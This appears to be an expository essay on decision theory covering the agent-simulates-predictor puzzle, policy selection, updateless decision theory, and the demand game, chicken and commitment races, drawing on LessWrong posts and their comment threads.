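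The prediction was correct, and so was the agent's simulation of the predictor. But an agent with too little computing power to run the predictor could have taken one box on evidential grounds, and a predictor that understood this would have put the million in, leaving the weaker agent $999,000 better off than the stronger one.

Evidential reasoning no longer helps the agent, because its choice is evidence about the box's contents only while it is uncertain of them. Once the agent has computed that the box is empty, the probability of that is 1 whichever action it considers. Drescher aimed the puzzle at updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes one box in the standard problem. An agent following the early form of that theory sets aside what it observes but still treats the results of its own calculations as settled.

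The sequence of events in the puzzle is consistent, though some of Slepnev's readers thought that the puzzle contradicted itself. The prediction seems to depend on the agent's choice when one works out what the predictor does, but not when one works out what the agent does. The agent treats the empty box as a fixed fact and ignores why it is empty, which is that the predictor expected the agent to treat it this way.

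This is easier to see by comparing policies, each of which lays down what the agent will do for each prediction it might compute. There are four:

| Agent's policy | Predictions that would come true | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever it computes | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, whatever it computes | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor expects | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
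| Do the opposite | Neither | $0, if an unsure predictor leaves the box empty |

The agent in the puzzle follows the policy in the second row, but would do much better with the policy in the first. The policy in the third row lets the predictor decide what the agent does. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which of the self-fulfilling predictions to show it.

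### The version with proofs

Slepnev made the puzzle precise by modeling both players as programs that search for proofs. The agent checks every proof up to some great length and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor has time to check only much shorter proofs, but it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. The agent can't make up for this by searching longer, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency.

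The predictor then reasons that the agent, which has time to run the predictor, will prove that the opaque box holds some amount *X*. The agent will then prove that taking one box pays *X* and taking both pays *X* + 1,000. It would take one box only if it had also proved that one box pays more than *X* + 1,000. But if it then took one box, its payoff would have to be both *X* and more than *X* + 1,000, so its axioms would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out. The predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes, whatever *X* is, and leaves the opaque box empty.

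After running the predictor, the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get nothing". It can't prove "if I take one box, I get a million", even though any predictor that could foresee one-boxing would have made that true. If it proved both, it could conclude that it doesn't take one box. In formal logic, a false assumption implies anything, so the agent could then prove that taking one box pays $1,001,000, or any other sum. It would take one box to get that sum, contradicting its proof that it doesn't. This can't happen if the agent's axioms are consistent, so there is no proof that taking one box pays a million.

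*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, a post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gets the same result without time limits. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. The predictor has a basic oracle and the strong axioms of standard set theory, while the agent has a more powerful oracle but weaker axioms, based on arithmetic. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

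If the two players exchange strengths, the agent gets the million. With the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor's predictions are correct, and therefore that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action pays more, so it takes one box. However, the exchange lets the agent trust the predictor and also stops the agent from running it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the harm comes from seeing the prediction and how much from being unable to trust the process behind it.

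An agent that searches for proofs could also win by stopping early. One of Slepnev's readers asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof above a certain length would earn it only $1,000. A comment on Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) describes such a case. If the agent searches only briefly and then takes one box, the predictor finds a short proof that it does so, and the agent gets the million.

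It is hard to build an agent that stops early here but keeps thinking when more thought would help. At some point in its search, having already checked that the predictor makes no mistakes, it would have to notice that the predictor could still prove what the agent was about to do. The comment concludes that such a point is very unlikely to exist for agents that rely on proofs, but quite likely to exist for agents that reason with probabilities.

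### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which a statement's price is its probability, and the prices improve the longer the market runs. Given enough time, the market also comes to give high probabilities to the conclusions of stronger axioms, so the puzzle no longer requires the predictor to have a logical advantage. Both players can use logical induction, with the agent running it for much longer.

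A standard agent of this kind still ends up taking both boxes. It faces the puzzle repeatedly and occasionally tries a random action to learn what it pays. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a post by Diffractor, explains why this goes wrong. The predictor is too weak to foresee the random trials, so a trial changes the agent's action without changing what is in the box. The agent therefore concludes from its trials that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. It takes both more and more often, until it is getting $1,000 a round.

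The agent's data are accurate, but they cover only what happens when it takes one box and the predictor didn't expect it to. *Predictable Exploration* suggests letting the agent find out what happens when the predictor can foresee that choice.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns this into a remedy called policy selection. The agent runs its market briefly and uses the resulting rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the market for much longer and takes the action the policy prescribes for what it has learned.

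Suppose the agent can run for a million steps and the predictor for 10,000, and the agent chooses its policy after 100 steps. At that point the agent hasn't worked out the prediction, but it can see that the predictor has time to repeat those 100 steps and find out which policy the agent chose. If the agent chose "take both boxes if that pays more once I know the contents", it would find an empty box and get $1,000. If it chose "take one box, whatever I learn", it would get $1,000,000, so it chooses that policy.

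The predictor repeats the 100 steps, finds the policy and puts the million in the box. The agent then keeps thinking, runs the predictor and learns that the million is there. It could now gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes, but it follows the policy and takes only the box with the million.

A weak predictor can't follow the agent's later thoughts, but it doesn't need to, because they can't change the action. If the agent had waited until step 20,000 to choose a policy, it would have had time to run the predictor first, and the predictor would have run out of time before the agent chose.

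The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to uncertainty. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can do so slightly more than 95% of the time and take both boxes otherwise, for an average of about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent should always take one box, because each percentage point of probability it shifts to taking both costs it $10,000 and earns it $10.

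### How early to choose

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone has picked a good moment for the early choice, and the method provides no way to find that moment. If the agent chooses too late, it already knows the prediction. Choosing too early is also a problem, because logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short run, as Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An agent that chooses after 100 steps may not yet understand that there is a predictor, and could bind itself to something absurd.

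The existing guarantees concern the long run. As the agent and the predictor face increasingly large versions of the puzzle, the agent settles on one-boxing and the predictor is eventually right every time. An agent that chooses earlier is immune to more kinds of unwelcome knowledge but takes longer to settle on sensible policies.

A reader suggested that the agent could check for puzzles like this at the very start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that its first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Poor early beliefs would do less damage if the agent could accurately judge how poor they were, because it could then choose the policy of waiting. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that it would judge them accurately.

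The agent could also use several stages, first deciding how to decide on a policy. Someone who had worked on such a scheme later commented on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the trade-off remains. More stages give more protection against harmful knowledge, but the first choice is still the least informed one. The commenter argues that no general solution exists, because an agent would have to know which information to avoid, and it could normally learn that only by thinking about the information.

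An agent can know too much even when it makes its earliest choice. In one of Demski's examples, a creator reads an agent's code and builds the agent only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before it has worked out that it exists, it will choose to plant them, and the creator will build it. But if its starting axioms already imply that it exists, it is never ignorant of its existence, and it may see no reason to plant them.

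Suppose the predictor in the box puzzle leaves the box empty unless it can confirm that the agent will take only that box. A policy of taking one box then pays more on average than taking both if the predictor has more than a 0.1% chance of following the early choice, which leaves a lot of room for error. But a policy-selecting agent has to choose early in every problem, including those where a bad early choice does a lot of harm.

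### Is the puzzle fair to the agent?

No way of making decisions does well in every possible problem. For example, a problem could reward only agents that choose by alphabetical order, and a sensible agent would lose out. Decision theorists therefore want to judge theories by fair problems, but they disagree about whether this puzzle is fair.

Chris Leong questions the puzzle's fairness in *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*. Some people call the standard version of Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent. The usual answer is that the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not how. Leong accepts this answer for the standard problem but doubts that it works here, because the predictor can follow only agents whose reasoning is simple enough. An agent that decided early to take one box would get the million, while one that reached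 the same decision after a long calculation might find the box empty.

This seems to be the best case against the puzzle, and it gets stronger as the predictor gets weaker. A program that always leaves the box empty is right about every agent that takes both boxes, but it hasn't predicted anything, and taking both boxes is plainly the right response to it. Somewhere between a perfect predictor and this program, the agent should stop caring what the predictor expects, and the puzzle's description doesn't specify where.

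The best argument on the other side comes from one of the answers to Leong. In it, the players face a long series of these puzzles, and each time both know what happened in all the earlier ones. A predictor that uses logical induction will then learn any regular pattern in the agent's choices, however complicated the agent's code. The payoff depends only on the policy, as it should in a fair problem, so an agent that keeps taking both boxes does badly only because of its policy.

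This argument is convincing for the series, but the series is an easier problem. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to do what it did last time. Taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round. An agent that gives the next round more than a thousandth as much weight as this one should take one box out of self-interest. The original puzzle has only one round, so the agent can't be rewarded later for leaving the $1,000 behind.

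There is also no agreed definition of fairness. One of the people who answered Leong had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory, and found that the puzzle fits none of them. Diffractor discusses a problem that shows why the obvious definition, that agents who take the same action should get the same payoff, isn't enough. There are two boxes, one plain and one shiny, and the shiny box is itself worth $10. A predictor works out which box a particular decision theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. An agent that uses that theory expects to find no money in whichever box it picks, so it takes the shiny one for $10. Agents with other theories take the plain box and get $1,000. The problem meets the definition, because everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount, but it is obviously rigged against one theory.

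The puzzle isn't rigged in that way if the predictor can respond to an early choice, because any agent that can choose its policy early enough can get the million. But an agent that has already run the predictor and found the box empty can only choose between $1,000 and nothing. Whether it could still have a reason to take one box is a question about updateless reasoning.

In another answer to Leong, a respondent defends the puzzle by saying that Drescher distilled it from real bargaining problems. The respondent also claims to have invented the $10 demand game and says that Soares and Fallenstein mistakenly credited it to Slepnev.

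### Why chicken is harder

In the puzzle, as in chicken, the stronger agent loses by treating the weaker player's output as fixed. In both cases, it could try a policy of ignoring what it computes. This table gives its payoffs against a weaker player that adjusts to its policy and against one that never adjusts, which means a predictor that always leaves the box empty or a driver who always goes straight:

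| Stronger agent's policy | Weaker player adjusts | Weaker player never adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Puzzle:** one box, whatever it computes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Puzzle:** both boxes, whatever it computes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Chicken:** straight, whatever it computes | 1 | −10 |
| **Chicken:** best response to what it computes | −1 | −1 |

Taking one box is worthwhile if there is even a 0.1% chance that the predictor adjusts. Going straight is worthwhile only if there is more than an 82% chance that the other driver adjusts, which matches the 18% limit on drivers who are committed regardless.

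The more important difference is what the weaker player wants. The predictor gains nothing from an empty box. It leaves the box empty only if it expects the agent to take both, and fills it if it expects the agent to take one. By the terms of the puzzle, it reasons correctly about the agent, so the column for a player that never adjusts doesn't apply, and one policy is clearly best. But a driver wants the other driver to swerve, so if the stronger driver yields to people who never adjust, the weaker driver has good reason to become one of them.

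The comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* include a case that combines the two games. One commenter proposed a proof-searching program that swerves in chicken unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. The commenter argued that a clever opponent couldn't exploit the program by becoming a madman who always goes straight, because the program could make this pointless by crashing on purpose. A second commenter asked whether the first would swerve against such a program if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate the first commenter. The second commenter wouldn't swerve, since the program would foresee this and swerve itself.

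The first commenter came to agree. A person who trusts that the program's axioms are consistent can predict the program better than it can predict itself, so they can safely go straight. This logical advantage wins the person the game in chicken, but when the predictor has it in Slepnev's proof version, it leads only to an empty box.

Solving the puzzle also doesn't guarantee success in chicken. Asymptotic decision theory, the subject of Diffractor's post, compares whole strategies such as "always take one box" instead of single actions, and it gets the million. Its developers still set it aside for quite a while because they believed that two agents using it would crash into each other in chicken. Diffractor found a mistake in that argument but couldn't prove that the theory does as well as it should in general.

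Choosing a policy early can still help in chicken. Demski observes that an agent that chooses its policy before it looks can bully opponents who merely react, or can refuse to be bullied by them. But whether it should go straight depends on whether the other driver will react, and choosing early leaves it less time to find out. In the same discussion, a reader argued that no player is best at every multiplayer game. When a game has several Nash equilibria and the players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. In chicken, going straight regardless of what one computes is the best policy against a driver who adjusts and the worst against one who has made the same choice.

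## Looking without yielding: updateless reasoning

A driver who refuses to look can't tell an opponent who would have adjusted from one who never will, even though the best replies to them are opposite. But looking at the commitment hurts the stronger agent in the bargaining games only because the agent then best-responds to it. The agent could instead look and still follow the policy that was best before it looked. Updateless decision theory is an attempt to describe such an agent.

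### Choosing a policy before the observation

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts the agent would have paid $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100.

Paying now gains the agent nothing, but before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays, because that policy is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, notes that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay when the moment comes, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

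Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) proposes a theory under which the agent pays. It treats the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and observes as input and returns an output. For each possible output, the agent considers what would happen in every world that might run or predict the program, including worlds that its input rules out. An agent that sees heads still counts the tails world, because the predictor in that world works out what the program does on seeing heads.

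An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite the name. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red. The policy that scores best over all possible orders is to divide the number of red balls left by the total left. An updateless agent therefore says 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, and zero once all five red balls are gone. An ordinary agent that updated its beliefs after every draw would give the same answers.

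The theory now has several versions, which *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* defines. Under UDT 1.0, an agent that receives an observation picks the action with the highest expected payoff if its program responds to that observation with that action, using the beliefs it held before the observation. Under UDT 1.1, it uses those same beliefs to find the best complete policy, then does what the policy prescribes.

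The two versions usually agree, but 1.1 is better at coordinating an agent with itself. Suppose two copies of an agent go hunting, one labelled 1 and the other 2. A copy can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3 to it. A copy that hunts the stag gets 10 if the other copy does too, and nothing otherwise. A 1.0 agent labelled 1 evaluates only its own action and has to guess what its program does when the label is 2. If it guesses "hare", it hunts a hare, and the other copy may do the same. A 1.1 agent compares whole policies and finds that hunting the stag under both labels is best.

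McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this version as a formula. For each policy *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over every way *E* that events might unfold, *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely the agent thinks *E* would be if it adopted *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much it values *E*. It does this before it receives any input. Afterwards it only has to look up what the winning policy prescribes.

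UDT 2 changes policies from input-output tables to programs and lets the agent decide how long to think before choosing one. Policy selection, the remedy for the agent-simulates-predictor puzzle, is similar but fixes the thinking time in advance.

### Facts the agent computes for itself

In the demand game, the result depends on how the stronger agent learns the demand. Suppose the weaker agent writes 9 on a card and the stronger agent sees the card through a camera. The 9 is then an input to the stronger agent's policy. The stronger agent compares policies such as "write 10 minus whatever the card shows" and "write 5 whatever the card shows". The weaker agent would have written 9 if it expected the first policy and 5 if it expected the second, so the stronger agent adopts the second.

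If there is no card, and the stronger agent instead finds the demand by running the weaker agent's program, then it learns the demand as a mathematical fact rather than as an input. Dai left such facts to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called how to handle mathematical uncertainty an open problem. In McAllister's formula, they enter through *M*. Once the agent has proved that the program returns 9, it gives no weight to any course of events in which the program returns something else, whatever policy it is considering. Writing 5 then scores 0 and writing 1 scores 1, so the updateless agent yields, as any other agent would.

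Ordinary updatelessness therefore protects the agent against what it observes, but not against what it learns by reasoning. Demski's post describes thinking longer as a kind of updating.

Logical updatelessness would extend the protection to computed facts. The agent would treat "this program returns 9" as it treats the card, and choose its policy using the beliefs it held before running the program. A commenter on Demski's post illustrated the idea with the game of chicken, in which even an agent that has proved its opponent won't swerve should perhaps still choose its own move as if the opponent could have swerved.

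Updateless reasoning is much harder to make precise for mathematical facts than for chance events. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, so it makes sense to ask what a policy would have earned on tails. But in one version of counterfactual mugging, a distant digit of π replaces the coin. An agent that has calculated the digit knows that the other case was never possible, yet to reason updatelessly it would have to keep giving that case weight. This kind of reasoning asks what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return, and Soares and Fallenstein treat it as a separate topic from choosing between policies.

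Demski wanted an agent's early beliefs to reflect every possibility its later calculations might reveal, so that a policy chosen early would respond sensibly to each. Nobody had found such beliefs by 2019. Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, but doubted that being updateless about logic made sense, and was uncomfortable treating the two differently.

### Crashing into someone who chose to be mad

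The discussion of the proof-searching chicken program under Demski's post depends on the same difference. The program's defender wanted an updateless agent to swerve for real madmen but crash into anyone who went mad in order to win. Against the second kind of opponent, the agent's choice affects both whether the cars collide and whether the opponent had a reason to go mad. An agent that crashes into people who went mad in order to win gives them no reason to do so, and the crash never has to happen.

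A critic answered that this requires logical updatelessness, which the program lacks. The program searches for the highest payoff it can prove each action guarantees, then takes the action with the best guarantee. Swerving guarantees −1, while going straight guarantees only −10 unless the program can prove that the other driver will swerve.

That program can't carry out the defender's plan. If the opponent is going straight, the program proves it, finds that going straight too would yield −10, and swerves. It doesn't take into account why the opponent is going straight, so the critic could safely go straight against it.

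The defender's original argument still holds for an agent that chooses its policy before proving anything about the opponent, and fails only for one that does the proof first.

The defender also listed how the program fares against other opponents. It goes straight against a driver who swerves whenever the other side doesn't. But it swerves against a driver whose rule is "go straight against anyone who would swerve for a madman", even though this driver would give way to an agent that never yields. Swerving for real madmen therefore makes the program yield to this driver too. The defender discounted the case because the driver has to work out how the program would treat somebody else.

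### Yielding only to commitments that would exist anyway

The defender's plan suggests a policy in which the stronger agent simulates the weaker one, yields to commitments fixed regardless of what the stronger agent does, and refuses those made for it to read. If the weaker agent reasons, the stronger one might tell the two kinds of commitment apart by running the simulation twice, once with the weaker agent believing that its opponent yields and once believing that it never does. The human in Slepnev's story would write 9 in the first run and something like 5 in the second. Someone who writes 9 both times is committed regardless of what the stronger agent does.

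Let *p* again be the share of opponents who are committed regardless. In the demand game, the agent gets $1 from each of them. The others know it will write 5 against them, so they write 5 too. The agent's average payoff is therefore *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. In chicken, the agent gets −1 from the committed drivers and 1 from the rest, for an average of 1 − 2*p*.

| Stronger agent's policy | Demand game | With *p* = 0.5 | Chicken | With *p* = 0.5 |
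|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and always yields | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Holds firm without looking | 5 − 5*p* | 2.50 | 1 − 11*p* | −4.50 |
| Looks and yields only to commitments fixed regardless | 5 − 4*p* | 3 | 1 − 2*p* | 0 |

For any *p* between 0 and 1, the last policy does best in both games. In the demand game, it earns *p* dollars more than not looking. A secret look would add the same amount, but with this policy the agent doesn't have to hide anything.

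The agent's test can deter pretenders even if it is fairly poor at catching them. An uncommitted player who demands $9 gets it if the test wrongly classifies them as committed, and gets nothing otherwise. Pretending therefore pays more on average than a safe $5 only if the test misses pretenders more than five times in nine. In chicken, pretending is worthwhile only if the test misses them more than nine times in eleven.

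The opposite mistake, refusing to yield to someone who really won't budge, loses the agent only $1 in the demand game but causes a crash in chicken. If half of all drivers are committed regardless, the policy beats always yielding only if the agent misjudges fewer than two in nine of those committed drivers. If 80% are committed, the limit falls to about one in eighteen.

Some opponents fit neither category. One example is a driver who goes straight against anyone who would swerve for a madman. In the two-run test, this driver swerves on learning that the agent never yields, and so looks like someone whose commitment was made to be read. The agent therefore goes straight. But the agent does yield to real madmen, so the driver follows its rule and goes straight too, and they crash.

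The weaker agent also has to know the policy. Demski's claim that an updateless agent can refuse to be bullied assumes, as game theory usually does, that players can find out each other's strategies. The weaker agent here may be unable to do that. The critic in the chicken discussion warned that thinking more can make an agent too hard to predict, so it misses chances to cooperate.

Even moderate doubt can wipe out the advantage over a visible refusal to look. Suppose a fraction *d* of the uncommitted opponents don't believe the policy and write 9, and the agent refuses them. Its average falls to *p* + 5(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). An agent that instead sends a one-line program to write 5, which everyone can check, averages 5(1 − *p*). The one-line program does better when more than a fifth of the uncommitted opponents have doubts if *p* is 50%, or more than one in twenty if *p* is 20%.

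### Opponents who become stubborn, or start out that way

Under this policy, an uncommitted opponent gets $5 and one who is committed regardless gets $9. Anyone who can become committed in this way before the stronger agent looks can gain $4, and so can anyone who builds a program to play for them. The agent therefore can't take the share *p* as given, because its own policy raises *p*.

An agent that never looks provides no such reward, because a program that always demands 9 gets nothing from it. The comparison therefore depends on how many stubborn opponents the lenient policy attracts. In the demand game, if the share of stubborn opponents would have been *p* against an agent that doesn't look, the lenient policy is better as long as that share stays below 1.25*p*. A rise from 20% to 25% eliminates its advantage. In chicken, crashes are much worse, so the share can grow from 10% to 55%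 before holding firm without looking would have been better.

If every opponent becomes stubborn, the agent gets $1, or −1 in chicken, which is what it would get by always yielding. So with a reliable test, the lenient policy is never worse than always yielding.

The obvious remedy is to refuse opponents who became stubborn for gain, but the stronger agent may be unable to identify them. The defender drew this line when distinguishing a madman from a madman who used to be smart. Suppose the stronger agent meets a program whose only instruction is to write 9. One author might have written it for use against anybody, and another because this particular opponent yields. The code is the same in both cases and writes 9 in every test, so the stronger agent would have to simulate the author to tell them apart, and the author may be unknown or dead.

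The commitment may have no author with a motive. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that game theory applies to creatures that don't reason at all, such as the side-blotched lizard with its three mating types. If hard bargainers do well against agents that yield, and successful types multiply, the share of hard bargainers will rise without anyone planning it. Each one is committed whatever the stronger agents do, but there would be fewer of them if the stronger agents had refused to yield.

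The stronger agent therefore needs to know whether there would be fewer opponents like this one if agents like itself refused them, not what the author intended. Simulating the opponent can't settle that. An agent that can't tell has to treat all the one-line programs alike. If it refuses every demand of 9, it averages 5(1 − *p*), the same as an agent that never looked.

### Whether to refuse the dollar after seeing the 9

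An agent that refuses gives up a guaranteed dollar when it can no longer gain anything by refusing. Some philosophers think no rational agent would refuse, however well agents that refuse do overall.

Their dispute is mostly about functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed with Nate Soares. It is closely related to updateless decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The critique accepts that people who take only one box usually end up far richer, but still counts taking both as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares measure rationality by how good a pattern of behaviour is for the agent, and by that standard taking one box is rational.

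*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a harsher case. A person must choose between two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and the right box is safe but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because it expected the person to take the right one. The person is alone in the universe and will never again face a predicted choice. Under functional decision theory, they should take the left box and die, because a policy of going left almost always saves $100 without setting off a bomb.

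Few people would accept that conclusion. Updateless reasoning is easier to accept in the demand game, where the agent loses a dollar instead of its life, and chicken lies somewhere in between. But it is harder to accept in another way, because the bomb is there only if the predictor made an almost impossible mistake, whereas nobody has to make a mistake for the agent to face a demand of 9. The opponent may be committed regardless.

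The better a policy of refusal works, the more likely it is that a 9 comes from a committed opponent. If every uncommitted opponent believes the policy and writes 5, only committed opponents write 9. An agent that reasoned this way would conclude that refusing is pointless and take the dollar. But uncommitted opponents could foresee that reasoning, and they would go back to writing 9. So the agent can't use the 9 itself as evidence that it should yield. It needs evidence that an opponent couldn't produce just by making the demand, such as the result of the two-run test.

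The argument for refusing after the fact is therefore an argument for having been an agent that refuses. That seems a good reason to build or become such an agent beforehand. But if an agent never adopted the policy, and its opponent had no reason to expect it, the argument gives the agent no reason to start refusing once it sees the 9.

### What an agent loses by not letting its actions depend on what it learns

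In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) argues that being updateless won't be enough to keep very capable AI systems from bargaining failures, contrary to a claim he had often heard. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well where the information is useful, but others may exploit the dependence. Ignoring the information prevents that exploitation but gives up the benefit of using it. Soto sees no rule for choosing between the two that works whatever the agent believes at the start. An agent that uses everything it knows to choose has already made its action depend on that information, while one that uses less may choose badly.

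The demand game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent can't tell the two kinds of commitment apart and initially believes that 10% of opponents are committed regardless. It decides to write 5 whatever it computes, expecting to average $4.50. If the true share is 95%, it will average 25 cents forever, when always yielding would earn $1.

The agent could instead learn the share from experience and start yielding once it passes 80%. But a large group of opponents who know about this rule can demand $9 until the agent gives in. Each early refusal costs them the $5 they could have had, and each later success earns them $4 more than that. After 100 refusals, they need 125 successes to break even, and they profit from any more. The original problem therefore returns, though more slowly, because the agent's policy depends on what it learns.

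Starting beliefs are also likely to be poor. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares going updateless to making a great many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding. The post also asks the reader to imagine that a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy could really have bound herself to do it. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* concludes that an AI agent should keep updating at least until it is smarter and knows more than its makers.

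An agent might try to avoid yielding by asking what it would have committed to in advance, given its present understanding. The answer depends on how much of that understanding it includes. If it includes its knowledge that this opponent demands 9, it will "commit" to writing 1, which is still yielding. If it leaves out nearly everything it has learned, it may commit to something foolish.

In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent fears information. He argued that such an agent learns freely and reacts to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent punishes it for learning something, and the punisher ought to lose by doing so.

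Updateless reasoning is right about looking in the demand game. An agent that looks and still writes 5 gets exactly what a blind agent gets, if the weaker agent finds both policies equally credible. The approach works even better in the password example, where no one gains from being stubborn. There, the weaker agent turns down a partnership because the stronger one could read its password and steal the profits. If the weaker agent could rely on the stronger one never to steal, even after reading the password, it would accept, and the stronger agent would get its 100 back.

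The exception for perverse agents also covers some reasonable ones. In Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak's model of cooperation, a partner leaves anyone who checks how much they could gain by betrayal. This is reasonable because people who check usually betray when the gain is large enough, and the partner can't see the policy of the rare person who wouldn't.

Soto accepted Yudkowsky's description of updatelessness and said that the objection had already assumed it. An updateless agent decides in advance which actions may depend on which facts. That decision can be wrong, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently, which matters most when two of them meet.

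Another commenter argued that a well-designed agent should never be worse off for knowing more, because it can always do what it would have done in ignorance. If it ever calculates that learning something would hurt it, the calculation shows where it would misuse the knowledge, and it can correct that part of its policy.

If opponents respond in the same way to "writes 5 blind" and "writes 5 whatever it sees", the best policy for an agent that looks is at least as good as writing 5 blind. The agent can write 5 whatever it sees, and it has many other policies to choose from.

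The proof assumes that opponents can recognise the policy, but a weaker agent facing a large and complicated program may be unable to do so. "At least as good" is also measured by the agent's starting beliefs, so the agent that expected 10% stubborn opponents and met 95% had still chosen the best policy by those beliefs. Soto makes this second point, and adds that full immunity to information would require an agent to be updateless about everything, which would throw away too much.

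The suggested correction also comes too late if the agent makes it after computing the 9. Like a refusal to look, it has to be in place before the weaker agent commits.

A third commenter proposed an agent that is updateless about observations but accepts whatever it computes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter was willing to accept some losses and suggested that the agent could limit them by other means, such as building another agent to act for it.

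This may be a sensible place to draw the line for most purposes, but it leaves the stronger agent exposed in this case. The stronger agent computes the weaker agent's demand, so it will yield and take its $1. Soto also objected that philosophers have long doubted that a sharp line separates facts of logic from facts of observation, and that some agents may keep exploiting those that accept every result of their own calculations. Building another agent does help in the demand game if the substitute is the one-line program that writes 5, but that program is protected because it cannot look at its opponent.

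**Improving the policy while thinking.** Another suggestion was to let the agent keep searching for better policies as it thinks and always act on the best one found so far. It could then adopt an ordinary updating policy wherever that was best, so it should never do worse than an agent that updates.

Whether this helps depends on how the agent uses its results. If it scores each new policy on the assumption that the weaker agent writes 9, because it has just computed that, "write 1" will score highest. To avoid that, it must keep scoring policies by how the weaker agent would have responded to them, which again requires logical updatelessness. Soto answered that the agent's starting beliefs must be limited, and probably fall far short of what would justify binding itself permanently. Demski had ended the 2019 post by proposing, more modestly, that an agent might learn from experience when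 to behave as an updateless agent would, without trying to be updateless from the start.

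## Commitment races: when both sides prefer not to look

In the demand game, the weaker agent gets $9 because it fixes its demand without adjusting to the stronger agent. The stronger agent can try to protect itself by also fixing its demand before it looks at the weaker agent's. If both do this, neither will lower its demand.

In a **commitment race**, each side wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to. In chicken, a driver who commits to going straight gets 1 if the other driver finds out in time and swerves. If both drivers commit before either finds out, they crash and each gets −10.

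Choosing whether to commit is itself a game. Suppose each driver either commits to going straight, without knowing what the other has done, or waits. A driver who waits sees whether the other has committed and, if so, swerves. If both wait, they play ordinary chicken, in which each goes straight one time in ten and gets an average payoff of −0.1.

| | Driver B waits | Driver B commits |
|---|---|---|
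| **Driver A waits** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **Driver A commits** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is chicken again, with committing in place of going straight. In two equilibria, one driver commits and the other waits, but the drivers can't tell from the table which of them should commit. In the third, each driver commits about 11% of the time and averages −0.2. They now crash in 2% of their meetings instead of 1%. Both would be better off if neither could commit, but a driver who alone gave up the ability would get −1 every time.

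The race does more damage in the demand game, where a clash is less painful and so deters fewer agents. Suppose two agents that wait would split the $10 evenly, while an agent that commits demands $9. Committing pays more than waiting unless the other agent is at least 80% likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits 80% of the time, and both get nothing in 64% of meetings. Each agent averages $1.80 instead of $5.

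### Why agents hurry to commit

Kokotajlo gives the general argument in *The Commitment Races problem*. It concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether it faces a bad choice by accident or because someone set out to exploit it.

An agent like this will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless giving in would invite enough further threats to outweigh the benefit. A child who thinks this way might still refuse to hand over their lunch money, because a bully who succeeds once will come back. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or the effect on reputation too small, for the risk of future threats to justify refusing.

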